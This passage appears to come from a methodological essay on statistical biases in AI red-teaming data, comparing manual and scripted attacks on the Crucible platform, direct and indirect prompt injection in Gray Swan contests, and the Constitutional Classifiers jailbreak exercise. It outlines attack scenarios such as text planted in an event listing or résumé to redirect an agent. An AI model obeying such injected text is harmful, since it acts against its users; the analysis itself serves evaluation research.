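In the transplant studies, the main way to leave the waiting list without a new heart was to die, so the bias made the operation look better than it was. On a challenge platform, the bias can go either way, because a player may quit or win before writing a script. Players who quit first add failures to the manual group, which makes scripts look better, while those who win first add successes, which makes scripts look worse.

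A player who meant to write a script later but lost interest after three messages counts as a manual failure. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in medicine in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*. In a comparison of surgery with no surgery for lung cancer, patients had six months in which to have the operation, and anyone who died while waiting for it would count as a death without surgery. The researchers caution that the size and direction of such biases are hard to predict.

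An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose there are 1,000 player–challenge pairs, and every attempt has a 2% chance of success, whether typed by hand or sent by a script. In 900 pairs, the player stops after ten failures. In the other 100, the player switches to a script after the tenth failure and makes up to 200 attempts in total. These players would have made just as many attempts by hand, so using a script doesn't change their chance of success.

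The formula for repeated tries gives any player an 18% chance of winning within ten attempts. About 165 of the 900 less persistent players and 18 of the 100 persistent ones do so, and all count as manual successes. The remaining 82 persistent players start their scripts, and about 80 of them win before reaching 200 attempts.

| | Manual label | Automated label |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 918 | 82 |
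| Solved pairs | 183 | 80 |
| Success per pair | 20% | 98% |
| Attempts | about 8,330 | about 4,810 |
| Success per attempt | 2.2% | 1.7% |

When results are counted by pair, the labels produce a gap of 78 percentage points in favour of a tool that does nothing. Counting by attempt reverses the bias and makes scripts look slightly worse, because each automated pair begins with ten typed failures that count against the script.

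In this example, it is enough to credit each attempt to the method the player was using when they sent it. Typing then has 183 successes in about 9,150 attempts, and scripts have 80 in about 4,000, a 2% success rate for both. Zheng and colleagues made the same correction when they moved the waiting year, and time-to-solve models build on it.

Deleting the ten typed failures from the automated pairs would not work. Players would still have solved 80 of the 82 pairs, because only persistent players got that far. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) explains why, using the question of whether a Nobel Prize lengthens life. Scientists must live long enough to receive the prize. Even if researchers count winners' survival only from the day of the award, the winners all had to live until then, and the scientists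 they are compared with did not have to. The paper concludes that the underlying problem is the difference between those who survive until treatment and those who do not, and that miscounted time is only a symptom. For the same reason, crediting each attempt to the right method may not be enough for real players, whose chances of success differ.

The comparison is biased against scripts if many players win early and few quit early. Suppose that nobody quits, and that players solve 600 of 1,000 pairs by typing within ten attempts. They switch to scripts for the other 400 and solve 200 of them, where more typing would have solved only 100. Scripts have doubled the success rate on those 400 pairs, yet the success rates by label are 100% for manual work and 50% for automation.

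### What Crucible's totals imply

The number of attempts under each label would help show which way the bias runs on Crucible. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These averages cannot be right as stated, because 868 automated sessions of 472.5 attempts would total about 410,000, and the whole dataset has 214,271. If the manual average is correct, manual sessions account for about 151,600 attempts, which leaves about 72 for each automated session.

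The averages fit the published total much better if they are per player–challenge pair instead of per session. With 347 automated pairs averaging 472.5 attempts and 6,280 manual pairs averaging 8.0, the total is about 214,200, within 100 attempts of the published figure. The paper's "per session" averages are therefore very probably averages per pair, and the table treats them that way. The table's last three rows are reconstructions from the published figures, and Mulla and colleagues do not report them.

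| | Automated pairs | Manual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 347 | 6,280 |
| Share solved | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Average attempts per pair | 472.5 | 8.0 |
| All attempts | about 164,000 | about 50,200 |
| Share of all attempts | 77% | 23% |
| Solved pairs per 100 attempts | 0.15 | 6.0 |

Manual play succeeded about 40 times as often per attempt as automation did, or about five times as often on the other reading, with 72 attempts per automated session. Neither figure shows that people write better attacks than scripts do, because scripts can send hundreds of weak variants with almost no effort, and players may turn to them only once a challenge has proved difficult. But quoting only automation's 22-point advantage per pair would leave out manual play's higher success rate per attempt.

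The paper's abstract gives 5.2% as the share of users who used automation, while its introduction gives it as the share of attacks. The reconstruction shows that the figure is the share of pairs, 347 of 6,627. Automation was rare by that measure, but those 347 pairs contain about three-quarters of all the attempts in the log.

Some of the difference between 472.5 and 8.0 surely comes from the extra effort that scripts make possible. But long efforts are also more likely to earn the automated label, so part of the difference would exist even if scripts had no effect on effort. *Estimation of the impact of hospital-onset SARS-CoV-2 infections* (Stimson, Pouwels and colleagues, 2022) deals with a similar problem. Patients who caught COVID-19 in English hospitals stayed 13 to 20 days longer, on average, than patients without it, depending on the phase of the pandemic. However, a patient who stays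 longer has more days on which to catch the virus. After accounting for the timing of infections and for differences between patients, the paper estimates that the infection itself added only 0.9 to 2.0 days.

Manual players on Crucible often stopped early, either because they gave up or because they succeeded. They failed to solve about 3,290 pairs, and even if every manual success had taken a single attempt, these failures could have averaged at most about 14 attempts each. Many of these players might have succeeded with a few hundred more messages, so their early departures make automation look better than it is. Players solved 2,992 pairs without any automated session, and by the same reasoning these took at most about 16 attempts on average. Some of those players would have turned to scripts if typing had failed, so their quick wins make automation look worse than it is. Mulla and colleagues'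 published figures do not show which effect is larger.

The paper's finding about speed is more clearly biased. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual efforts took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes. They describe manual play as about 5.2 times faster, although these medians give a ratio of 7.7. A player who succeeds by typing in the first minute never needs a script, so the quickest successes are almost by definition manual. For hybrid pairs, timing starts at the player's first message, even if the player typed it long before starting the script.

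Mulla and colleagues note that players who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes are unlikely to build an automated solution, and that a script that succeeds very quickly may look manual in the log. They therefore warn readers to interpret the solving times carefully. The same caution applies to the success rates, because they depend on the same labels.

### Labels for strategies

Researchers can also sort attacks by their wording, for example by whether the attacker claims authority or invents an emergency. Mulla and colleagues explored several such categories and found that automation predicted success better than technique did. One would expect this if the automation label partly measures persistence.

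Dziemian and colleagues based a ranking on wording in their contest on indirect prompt injection. They used a language model to describe up to eight strategies in each submission, then grouped the more than 150,000 descriptions by similarity into nearly 1,000 clusters. They used language models to condense the clusters and checked the result by hand, ending with a list of 27 strategies. They then applied the list to every attempt, including those that players never submitted for judging. The average attempt received about four labels. The researchers inspected the list, but they report no error rate for the labelling.

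Text that imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of 13,878 attempts. Telling the agent to stop thinking critically succeeded in 4.1% of attempts, and offering rewards or threatening punishment succeeded in 4.0%. Emotional appeals had the lowest rate, at 1.6%. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Only 6,575 attempts used rewards or threats, so chance alone could easily explain the 0.3-point gap between that strategy and the top one, even if all the attempts were independent.

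Even with larger samples, strategy labels would not support a comparison of treatments, which requires something a researcher could give to one group and withhold from another. A researcher could assign one group to use a script on a challenge, even if logs record script use poorly. A strategy label can't be assigned this way because the typical attempt has three other labels, and nothing specifies what they should be. The groups also overlap, so a successful attempt with four labels counts as a success for four strategies, even though the ranking compares those strategies with one another.

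Overlap can make a useless strategy look good. Suppose attempts using strategy B succeed 6% of the time and all others succeed 2% of the time, while strategies A and C have no effect. If players also use B in 80% of the attempts that use A, A's success rate will be 5.2%. If they also use B in only 10% of the attempts that use C, C's rate will be 2.4%. A would rank far above C, but an attacker who added A to an existing text would gain nothing. To find out what A contributes, a researcher would have to send the same text to the same target with and without it.

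Overlap between labels appears to matter in the published counts. The average of the 27 success rates, each weighted by its number of attempts, is about 3.4%, while the success rate for the whole contest was 3.2%. The two figures would be equal if every attempt had the same number of labels. They differ because successful attempts had more labels, about 4.3 on average compared with 4.0 for all attempts. An attack that someone has refined all afternoon has room for more techniques than a one-line first try, so effort probably affects these labels too.

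Some labels partly describe the task the organisers set. About 44% of attempts told the agent to act silently or hide what it was doing, and 3.0% of these succeeded. Most scenarios required the agent to conceal the harmful action, so many players would have included such an instruction whatever their plan of attack. Its low success ranking therefore doesn't show that attackers would do better without it.

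A strategy's success rate can also depend heavily on a few people. Dziemian and colleagues warn that one participant may send many attempts using the same strategy, and they kept these attempts because they saw no clear way to correct for them. When they looked for attacks that worked widely with only small changes, the largest group they found had 63 nearly identical texts, all written by one player. The texts all presented the interaction as a simulation, and together they succeeded in 21 scenarios against nine models. The strategies also ranked differently when the researchers replayed a sample of successful attacks.

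## Which targets each method was tried on

The third premise is that both methods faced the same targets. Outsiders can partly check this for Crucible because Mulla and colleagues published each method's success rate on each of the 30 challenges.

### How the mix of targets can reverse a comparison

Suppose there are only two challenges, and players type their attacks in 100 player–challenge pairs and use scripts in another 100. These numbers are invented.

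| | Typing | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenge | 72 of 90 solved (80%) | 9 of 10 solved (90%) |
| Hard challenge | 1 of 10 solved (10%) | 18 of 90 solved (20%) |
| Both together | 73 of 100 solved (73%) | 27 of 100 solved (27%) |

Scripts do better than typing by 10 percentage points on each challenge but worse by 46 points overall, because script users mostly attacked the hard challenge. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Difficulty is a confounder, so the fair comparison is within each challenge.

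A different mix of easy and hard pairs can also create a gap between equally good methods. If scripts made no difference, their users would solve 80% of the 10 easy pairs and 10% of the 90 hard ones, for a total of 17 out of 100, compared with 73 for typing.

Standardisation corrects for this by recomputing one group's rate as if it had faced the other group's mix of targets:

standardised manual rate = sum over challenges of (automated pairs × manual success rate) ÷ total automated pairs

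In the invented example, typists would also solve 17 of 100 if they faced the same mix of targets as the script users. The script users solved 27, so their 10-point advantage reappears.

### Standardising the Crucible rates

For each Crucible challenge, Mulla and colleagues give the number of players, the share who used automation, and the success rate for each method. Multiplying the number of players by the share gives roughly how many used automation. Multiplying that result by the manual success rate gives the number who would have been expected to solve the challenge by hand.

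The table covers four challenges. Players had to extract protected information from a chatbot in bear4, make a model produce a specified phrase in puppeteer3, get an agent to run system commands in brig1, and reveal a hidden database table in popcorn.

| Challenge | Players | Share automated | Automated pairs | Manual success rate | Expected solves by hand | Solves with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
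| bear4 | 492 | 8% | 39.4 | 84% | 33.1 | 37.4 |
| puppeteer3 | 336 | 10% | 33.6 | 52% | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| brig1 | 311 | 5% | 15.6 | 4% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| popcorn | 26 | 85% | 22.1 | 0% | 0 | 11.1 |
| All 30 challenges | 6,627 | 5% | 344.5 | | 164.6 | 237.7 |

The standardised manual rate is 164.6 ÷ 344.5, or 47.8%, almost the same as the published 47.6%. The automated rate, recomputed from the same rounded figures, is 69.0%. Standardisation therefore narrows the gap from about 22 points to about 21.

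This result depends heavily on two challenges that no manual pair solved, popcorn and deeptweak. In deeptweak, players had to make a model produce output that met exact criteria. The two challenges account for 11% of the automated pairs but only about 0.3% of the manual ones. Without them, the standardised manual rate rises to 53.7% and the automated rate to 71.0%, a gap of about 17 points.

On the 28 challenges other than popcorn and deeptweak, script users favoured targets that were easier for manual users. The unadjusted gap on those 28 is about 23 points, and the mix of challenges accounts for about a quarter of it. The full set obscures this pattern because popcorn and deeptweak lower the standardised manual rate.

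The zero for popcorn is especially doubtful because only about four players attacked it without any automation, which leaves very little overlap between methods. If players working by hand could have solved it half the time, the standardised manual rate for all 30 challenges would be 51.0%. Mulla and colleagues report a median manual solving time of 167 minutes for popcorn, which is hard to reconcile with nobody having solved it by hand. Some players may have found the answer in a typed session after using a script, so their pairs counted as automated. The zero for deeptweak is more reliable because it rests on about 17 manual pairs.

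The calculation can also be reversed by giving script users the manual players' mix of challenges. Their success rate would then be about 64%, compared with 48% for manual play. This estimate is less reliable because two challenges with about nine automated pairs between them supply 15% of the weight, so a few lucky or unlucky scripts could shift it by several points.

Using the automated mix shows how much better script users did than typists on the challenges where people chose to use scripts, while using the manual mix shows this for the challenges that typists chose. Chouldechova and colleagues would call each mix a goal distribution, which they ask researchers to specify before comparing success rates. A red team would ideally use a third mix, weighted towards the attacks it most needs to prevent.

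All the inputs are rounded to whole percentages. If every rounding error were in the same direction, the 47.8% could be wrong by about three points, though the real error is probably much smaller. For any single challenge, small samples are a bigger problem than rounding, since 17 of the 30 challenges have fewer than ten automated pairs and some have only one or two.

### Where manual play did better

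Manual players had the higher success rate on five challenges:

| Challenge | Manual success rate | Automated success rate | Automated pairs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | 33% | 27% | 17 |
| whatistheflag3 | 51% | 50% | 13 |
| squeeze2 | 57% | 50% | 6 |
| librarian | 41% | 25% | 4 |
| squeeze3 | 9% | 0% | 2 |

These five challenges are weak evidence for Mulla and colleagues' suggestion that automation suits systematic search and that manual play sometimes suits creative reasoning. In librarian, players attack a database through a language model, and the paper describes popcorn as similar, with a different database structure and extra controls. Yet manual play did better on librarian and automation on popcorn. Librarian has only about four automated pairs and popcorn about four manual ones, so each result depends on a few people.

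Automation had the higher rate on the other 25 challenges, including most of those with enough automated pairs for a meaningful comparison. This consistency is more informative because it makes it unlikely that one or two unusual challenges produced the whole gap.

### The warning about hard challenges

Mulla and colleagues warn that players have more reason to write a script when a challenge proves very hard. They think this may exaggerate automation's advantage on the hardest types of challenge.

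The published shares don't show that scripts were concentrated on hard challenges in general. About 3% of pairs were automated on the six challenges that at most 12% of players solved, compared with about 5% on the seven that more than 70% solved. Popcorn and deeptweak fit the warning better, with automated shares of 85% and 48%, but players solved them more often than the six hardest challenges.

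If scripts had gone mostly to hard challenges, the overall gap would also have understated automation's advantage, not exaggerated it.

The warning is more convincing for players within a single challenge, because those who win quickly never need a script. Standardising by challenge can't correct for this, because it treats everyone who attempted the same challenge as comparable.

The mix of challenges therefore explains between almost none and a quarter of the gap. The remaining 17 to 21 points could come from effort, skill, how the labels sorted players, or the scripts themselves.

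### Direct and indirect attacks

The 2025 contest on Gray Swan Arena produced a much larger gap, this time between direct attacks, where the attacker talks to the agent as its user, and indirect attacks, where the attacker plants text in something the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect ones succeeded, and breaks both rates down by the kind of rule the agent had to violate.

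| What the agent did wrong | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Indirect rate ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a forbidden action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 8.8 |
| Leaked confidential information | 29.8% | 7.8% | 3.8 |
| Produced forbidden content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 3.3 |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | no figure | 7.0% | no figure |
| Any of these | 27.1% | 5.7% | 4.8 |

Differences in the mix of these four categories can't explain the gap. The lowest indirect rate, 15.9%, is about twice the highest direct rate, 7.8%, so indirect attacks would have the higher overall rate however the categories were weighted.

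But the categories are broad, and the scenarios inside them may differ in difficulty. According to the paper, the organisers encouraged players to try both direct and indirect attacks in all 44 scenarios. In its summary of the results, however, Gray Swan describes the target behaviours as split between the two kinds. The paper's five example scenarios fit Gray Swan's description, since three are labelled direct and two indirect. In both indirect examples, the platform inserts the player's text at a fixed point in the output of one of the agent's tools, so the player cannot address the agent as its user.

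Two examples, both about prohibited actions, show how much else can change along with the route. In the direct one, the player must get an email assistant to send at least ten people spam promoting a cryptocurrency scam, which the assistant's instructions repeatedly forbid. In the indirect one, the player plants text in a listing of local events to make a calendar assistant delete all of the user's events for 2025. That assistant's instructions tell it to delete events when the user explicitly asks, but none of its listed rules forbids mass deletion. If the indirect attack succeeds more often, the reason could be the route, the weaker instructions, or the fact that deleting events is part of a calendar assistant's normal work.

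The other indirect example was more heavily guarded. In it, the player adds text to a résumé to get a high score from a hiring assistant that is instructed to give the lowest score to any résumé that asks for a high one. The examples are too few to show which kind had the harder scenarios on average.

The timing may have differed too. The contest's rules page, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, describes four weekly waves that each added new behaviours and models, but it does not list which kinds of attack each wave contained. If most of the indirect scenarios opened in later waves, players would have had more practice by the time they reached them. According to the page, every category would include both kinds of attack, but the published results have no indirect rate for conflicting objectives.

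The prize rules also affected how many attempts each target received. The leaderboard for total breaks credited a player only once for each behaviour on each model. A player aiming for that leaderboard therefore had good reason to move on after breaking an easy target, but could fail hundreds of times on a hard one. This lowers the success rate per attempt on hard targets and so widens any gap between easy and hard scenarios. A separate prize pool rewarded the number of breaks, up to a limit.

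The gap was much smaller in the end for the strongest players. The 22 models and 44 behaviours made at most 968 targets, and each of the top five players broke 924 of them, missing at most 44. Even if all the missed targets had belonged to one kind of attack, both kinds would have worked for these players in a large majority of cases, unless one kind had very few scenarios.

It's also unclear what the 27.1% and 5.7% are percentages of. The contest had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.5%, far below the 12.7% the paper gives for both kinds of attack together. The paper describes its rates as successes divided by user sessions, but the published rates for individual models match successes divided by chats. The breakdown must use another total or some form of averaging.

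These results are evidence that the contest's indirect scenarios were easier to break than its direct ones. They don't show that an attacker who switched from the direct to the indirect route would be nearly five times as successful. Showing that would require testing both routes on the same agent, with the same instructions and the same harmful goal, during the same period.

### Models that changed or joined late

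The model behind a challenge can change while the challenge keeps its name. Even if the model stays the same, players may learn how to beat it. Two attempts at the same challenge six months apart may therefore have quite different chances of success, so a fair comparison has to treat the date of each attempt as part of the target.

Crucible's log covers 400 days, and Mulla and colleagues report that some challenges changed models during the study. Their record of models, which covers 23 of the 30 challenges, suggests that this was a small problem. Ten of the 23 switched to a newer model on 25 March 2025, four days after the data ended. Only one challenge, probe, moved to a different model within the study period, two days after its first recorded start. Another, fragile, briefly moved to a different hosting company, with what appears to be the same model. The recorded changes are very unlikely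 to have produced the gap between methods, though any changes on the other seven challenges could still matter.

When each challenge opened may matter more. The record for the original whatistheflag challenge starts in February 2024, popcorn's in November 2024, and deeptweak's at the end of January 2025, seven weeks before the data ended. The two challenges with the highest shares of automation therefore both opened late. Their players may have had better tools and more experience than those who tried the early challenges.

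Dreadnode could test this by comparing manual and automated pairs that began on the same challenge in the same week. But 30 challenges over 57 weeks would make up to 1,710 groups, and with only 347 automated pairs, most groups would have none. Longer periods would put more pairs in each group but would also mix players who faced different conditions.

Models are also harder to rank when some join a contest late. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 Gray Swan contest near the end and received 13,958 chats, while most of the other models received between 57,000 and 119,000. Attackers succeeded in 2.50% of the chats with o3, which made it the sixth most robust of 22 models. According to the contest's paper, the late start may have inflated this rate. The rates for models present from the first week include players' early failures, but by the time o3 joined, players already had attacks that worked on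 other models. Many attacks transferred from one model to another, according to the same paper.

Chance also affects o3's rate, which is based on only 349 successes. Even if every chat were independent, the margin of error would be about a quarter of a percentage point either way. Four other models had rates between 2.41% and 2.58%, so o3's exact rank among them means little.

GPT-5.1 joined the later contest on indirect prompt injection at the start of its second wave. Dziemian and colleagues note that its success rate covers only that wave, while most other models' rates also include the first. GPT-5.1 therefore faced a different set of scenarios and players who had already practised on other models. If the second wave's scenarios were harder, these two differences would push its rate in opposite directions, and their effects cannot be separated using the published total.

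Some evidence suggests that practice mattered less than one might expect. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so the success rate stayed fairly steady over the contest. It should have climbed if players had been improving quickly against unchanged targets. However, successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because players had found something that worked and reused it. The researchers also link sharp rises in successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of attack templates that worked widely. The average could also have stayed steady while players learned if the scenarios became harder at the same time.

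DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B were also tested on fewer scenarios. They cannot process images, so they were left out of the eight in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. This affects comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because attacks on it succeeded in 16.2% of attempts in those eight scenarios, compared with 8.5% overall. Across all models, the two rates were nearly the same, at 3.1% and 3.2%. Dziemian and colleagues point out that Gemini would still have the highest rate without the screenshot scenarios, but by a much smaller margin. Comparing it with the three text-only models on the 29 scenarios they shared would be fairer than using the overall rates, but would not correct for differences in how players divided their attempts among those 29.

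## Who takes part and who chooses which method

The mix of challenges leaves at least 17 points of Crucible's gap unexplained. Script users may have been better players, but the fourth premise assumes that users of both methods were similarly skilled and persistent.

Players choose whether to join the platform and then which method to use for each challenge, and both choices affect what a log can show. The choice to join mainly limits whom the result describes. If only security professionals had signed up, even a perfectly fair comparison would only show how much scripts help security professionals. The choice of method is a more direct threat, because it can create a gap in results between script users and typists even when scripts help nobody. Recruiting a more representative crowd would not fix this, since players would still choose their own methods.

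The choice to take part and the choice of method probably both affected Crucible's data. Mulla and colleagues traced 598 users to Singapore and 559 to the United States, together about two-thirds of the total. They attribute this partly to particular events and targeted outreach, and the platform hosted official contests at Black Hat, a security conference, and at GovTech Singapore. They also report that automation use and success rates varied by region. A confounder that differs between regions, such as experience or training, may therefore have influenced both method and success. Players solved the challenge in 25% of sessions from the United States and 13% of those from Singapore, although the country figures cover fewer than half of all sessions.

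Who signs up can also bias the comparison between methods. Suppose prompting and programming skill are unrelated in the general population, but people only sign up if they are good at one or the other. A player who can't program must then be good at prompting, while a player who can program may not be. Players who type prompts by hand would therefore be better prompters, on average, than those who use scripts, and a comparison based on the log would underestimate the value of scripts.

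### Skill as a common cause

The comparison is meant to measure how much scripting helps people solve challenges, but skill affects both scripting and solving. Writing a script takes some technical ability, and skilled people are also more likely to solve challenges. Script users would therefore solve more challenges even if scripting had no effect.

An invented example shows that skill alone could produce Crucible's published rates. Suppose that experts solve 80% of the challenges they attempt and novices solve 45%, whichever method they use. Experts make up 70% of the automated player–challenge pairs but only 7.5% of the manual ones. Then:

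automated rate = 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 45% = 69.5%

manual rate = 0.075 × 80% + 0.925 × 45% = 47.6%

These are exactly the rates that Mulla and colleagues report, yet nobody in the example gains anything from a script.

The imbalance needed is large. Crucible had 347 automated pairs and 6,280 manual ones, so experts would have used scripts in about a third of their pairs and novices in fewer than 2% of theirs. A smaller imbalance would still matter. If experts made up 40% of the automated pairs, the automated rate would be 59%, and skill would account for about half of the published gap. (How much hidden difference in skill it would take in general is a question for sensitivity analysis.)

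Players may sort themselves by skill this strongly, because people who can't program will rarely run scripts, even with the sample code that Dreadnode supplies. Crucible's log can't directly show whether they do. Birdwatching projects estimate volunteers' skill from their past records, but the median Crucible player attempted only two challenges, which is very little to base an estimate on.

### Programming and prompting

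One objection to the example is that it treats skill as a single ability. Writing a script takes programming ability, while breaking a chatbot may depend more on a feel for language and persuasion. If these abilities are unrelated among players, good programmers will use more scripts but be no better at finding attacks, and skill will not be a confounder.

Some evidence suggests that hacking contestants can be poor at prompting. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on a study of how 41 of a contest's 95 participants worked with an AI assistant. The researchers found that ineffective prompts and poorly specified context often held players back more than the model's reasoning did. But directing an assistant is a different task from deceiving a target, and the best hackers may still have been better at prompting than the rest.

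Experiments with language models as attackers show more clearly how much ability matters, because researchers can measure an attacking model's ability and choose its method. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four published methods that imitate human red teamers. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that refusals would not distort the results. They measured ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

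Attackers' average success across targets rose almost linearly with their exam scores. Against a single target, success usually followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores. The median curve implies that, against a target that scored 62%, an attacker with the same score would succeed on about 31% of harmful requests. An attacker that scored 40% would succeed on about 9% with the same methods available.

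The attacker's ability may have inflated earlier results for one method in the same experiments, Crescendo, which escalates its requests over several turns. Crescendo did well when its developers introduced it, but when Panfilov and colleagues gave all four methods the same query budget, it did worse overall than two of the others. They attribute its original success to the use of GPT-4, a highly capable model, as the attacker.

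Panfilov and colleagues also found that attackers' success correlated most strongly with scores on the social science parts of the exam, such as psychology, and less strongly with science and mathematics scores. They suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, but they caution that the correlations do not establish a cause. The pattern gives the objection some support. However, all the correlations were high, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. If people are similar, script users will often be better prompters too, but nobody has measured this for Crucible's players.

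Programming skill probably matters more in some challenges than in others. It should help in popcorn, where the target has a database, and in turtle, where the target can run shell commands. It should matter less in whatistheflag, where the player must talk a chatbot into revealing a secret. Yet players solved all of the roughly 20 automated pairs on whatistheflag, compared with 71% of the manual ones. Either scripts help with this kind of task too, or the players who used them were better at it or more persistent.

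Skill at prompting could also make people less likely to use scripts, since those who succeed quickly by hand don't need them. If script users were mostly good programmers who had struggled with prompting, the published gap would understate how much scripts help. Differences in skill could therefore bias the comparison in either direction, though a bias in favour of scripts is more likely because skill at programming and skill at prompting tend to go together.

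### How uneven the players are

Skill can bias a comparison only if players differ in skill. Players clearly differ, though not necessarily in skill. On Crucible, a few very active players raised the average to 128 attempts, against a median of 18, and about two in five players never solved a challenge.

Activity was even more concentrated in the contest on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues report that the top 50 of its 464 participants accounted for about 88% each of attempts, submissions for judging, and successes. Those 50 made nearly 4,800 attempts each on average, compared with about 80 for each of the other participants.

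The figures are better evidence of persistence than of skill, though the researchers take them as a sign that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. If the same 50 people made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. The top participants may still have been more skilled, for instance if they spent more time on difficult models or if different people made up the top 50 on each measure, but the concentration of successes alone does not show this.

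The most widely successful attack texts also came from few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical texts, the largest of which was the group of 63 by one player. Three of the others also came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the last. The search method made this outcome more likely because it grouped very similar texts, and one person's edits of a single text are usually very similar. The result is good evidence that players reused what worked, but weaker evidence that only a few people could find such attacks.

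This concentration also matters for comparisons between models. Dziemian and colleagues report that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and that models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. They conclude that the differences in robustness come from the models, not from uneven attention. But the attackers could still have differed in skill from model to model, since most participants skipped any given model and a few people did most of the attacking. The random pseudonyms support the conclusion better than the number of attackers does, because they made it less likely that strong players all chose the same models.

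### Why attempts by one person are not independent

Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attack attempts succeeded in tool-use scenarios, where the agent uses software tools such as email or shopping functions. The 95% confidence interval is 4.68% to 4.96%. Getting an interval this narrow requires counting each of roughly 90,000 attempts as a separate piece of evidence.

Attempts by the same person are usually more alike than attempts by different people. If a player sends 1,000 slightly edited copies of one text, most may fail, or many may work, for the same reason. The results then contain much less information than one attempt each from 1,000 people. Even when players write new texts, their skill and habits carry over from one attempt to the next.

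Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per person, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one person's results are to each other. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails.

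Participants in the contest made an average of 585 attempts each. Dziemian and colleagues do not report ρ. If ρ is 0.05, which is fairly low, the design effect is 1 + 584 × 0.05, or 30.2. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of 30.2, about 5.5, so the margin of error rises from 0.14 percentage points to 0.77 and the interval becomes 4.05% to 5.59%.

The 585 attempts cover all three kinds of scenario, and the tool-use scenarios alone had about 194 attempts per participant. But the formula assumes that everyone made the same number of attempts. When the numbers differ widely, m should be an average weighted by each person's number of attempts. If the top 50 participants made 88% of the tool-use attempts in equal shares, this average would be about 1,400.

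| Assumption about tool-use attempts (ρ = 0.05) | Design effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent, as published | 1 | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| 194 per person | 10.7 | 4.36% to 5.28% |
| 585 per person | 30.2 | 4.05% to 5.59% |
| 50 people make 88% of attempts | about 71 | 3.6% to 6.0% |

The published success rates were 3.13% for agents that operate a computer through screenshots and 2.51% for coding agents, with intervals that do not overlap. With a design effect of 30.2, the intervals widen to 2.2% to 4.1% and 1.9% to 3.1%. They now overlap, and the order of the two rates could easily be due to chance. The rate for tool use is still clearly higher than for coding. A proper analysis would compare each participant's results across the three settings, which could make the differences more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

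Clustering has a smaller effect on Crucible's comparison of methods because the unit there is the player–challenge pair. If the 347 automated pairs were independent, the margin of error on their 69.5% success rate would be about 5 points. With four pairs per person and a ρ of 0.3, it would be nearly 7, still far smaller than the 22-point gap. Clustering makes a rate less precise without biasing it, so widening the interval to account for it doesn't correct the bias from skilled players' preference for scripts.

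### Prizes and screening

The rewards that operators offer influence who takes part and how hard they try. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the highest scorer won $8,000, second place won $3,500, and the prizes fell to $250 for seventh. People who expected to finish near the top had a strong reason to continue, while a beginner in 300th place had little to gain from doing so. Such a contest is good at finding attacks, but its average participant may try much less hard than its best ones.

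The same contest gave prizes for the shortest attacks, so players kept working on challenges that were already broken, because a rival could "steal" a prize by finding a shorter attack. If a contest paid only for the first break, players would have no financial reason to continue once someone had won. The number of successes per challenge would then be a poor measure of its difficulty.

Prizes can also determine which method a player uses. If a contest rewards shorter attacks, players may write scripts to shorten them, because the work is repetitive. Some HackAPrompt teams partly automated this step. Players who use scripts mainly for this purpose have succeeded before they start scripting. The contest's log could therefore show that script users nearly always succeed, even if no script had ever found a new attack.

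Some organisers admit only selected participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the AI company Anthropic tested filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, nearly all through an application form. One of its language models graded applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the company invited the highest scorers.

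The researchers estimate that 183 of those invited became active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, and none found a universal jailbreak. Because they were chosen for skill, their failure is more informative than a random crowd's would be. Selecting for ethics as well was sensible given the subject, but it excluded some of the people most like the attackers the filters are meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are only a subset of potential adversaries.

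The payments, of up to $15,000 per report, also shaped what people did. An answer counted towards payment once it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards, and Sharma and colleagues note that participants might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading instead of defeating the filters. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to include many of the points that earned credit. These were sensible responses to the rules, but they mean that the success rate partly measures skill at satisfying a grader.

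### Volunteers as the human baseline for AI agents

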